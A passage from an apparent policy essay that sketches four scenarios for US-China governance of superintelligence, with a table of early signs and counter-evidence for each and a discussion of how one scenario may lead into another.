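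Attention to superintelligence could also fade if AI remained a useful assistant and accidents stayed small. Voters would go back to worrying about prices and health care, and officials would stop preparing for superintelligence. That would be reasonable if progress had really slowed, but dangerous if companies were keeping their strongest models private, because the public would see little change while the risk grew.

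| Path | Early signs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed rivalry | The AI dialogue meets outside leaders' summits; both governments publish the same definition of an incident; one reports a minor accident of its own | A chip or Taiwan dispute ends the talks for a year |
| Binding limit after a disaster | Both governments accept one account of a serious accident; one stops a programme before the other does; inspectors test their methods against a team trying to cheat | Each government blames the other, or new rules apply only at home |
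| Unchecked race | China merges its leading AI projects; the US starts a state AGI programme; either government weakens testing to save time | Both keep outside evaluators in their laboratories as AI takes over research |
| Fading attention | Fewer voters name AI as a top issue; dialogue sessions lapse without protest; governments cut their testing institutes | Incidents keep producing hearings and new duties for companies |

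No single sign is enough to show which path events are taking. China might merge AI projects to save money, for example, and a government might report a minor accident mainly for publicity. Two or three signs of the same path within a year would be much better evidence.

The paths can also follow one another. An accident could abruptly end a period of fading attention, and an unchecked race could frighten both governments into accepting a limit, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to bring about the test ban. An alert channel, tested inspection methods and officials who know their counterparts all take years to build, so modest agreements made in a quiet period could determine whether the next disaster leads to a binding limit or a race.
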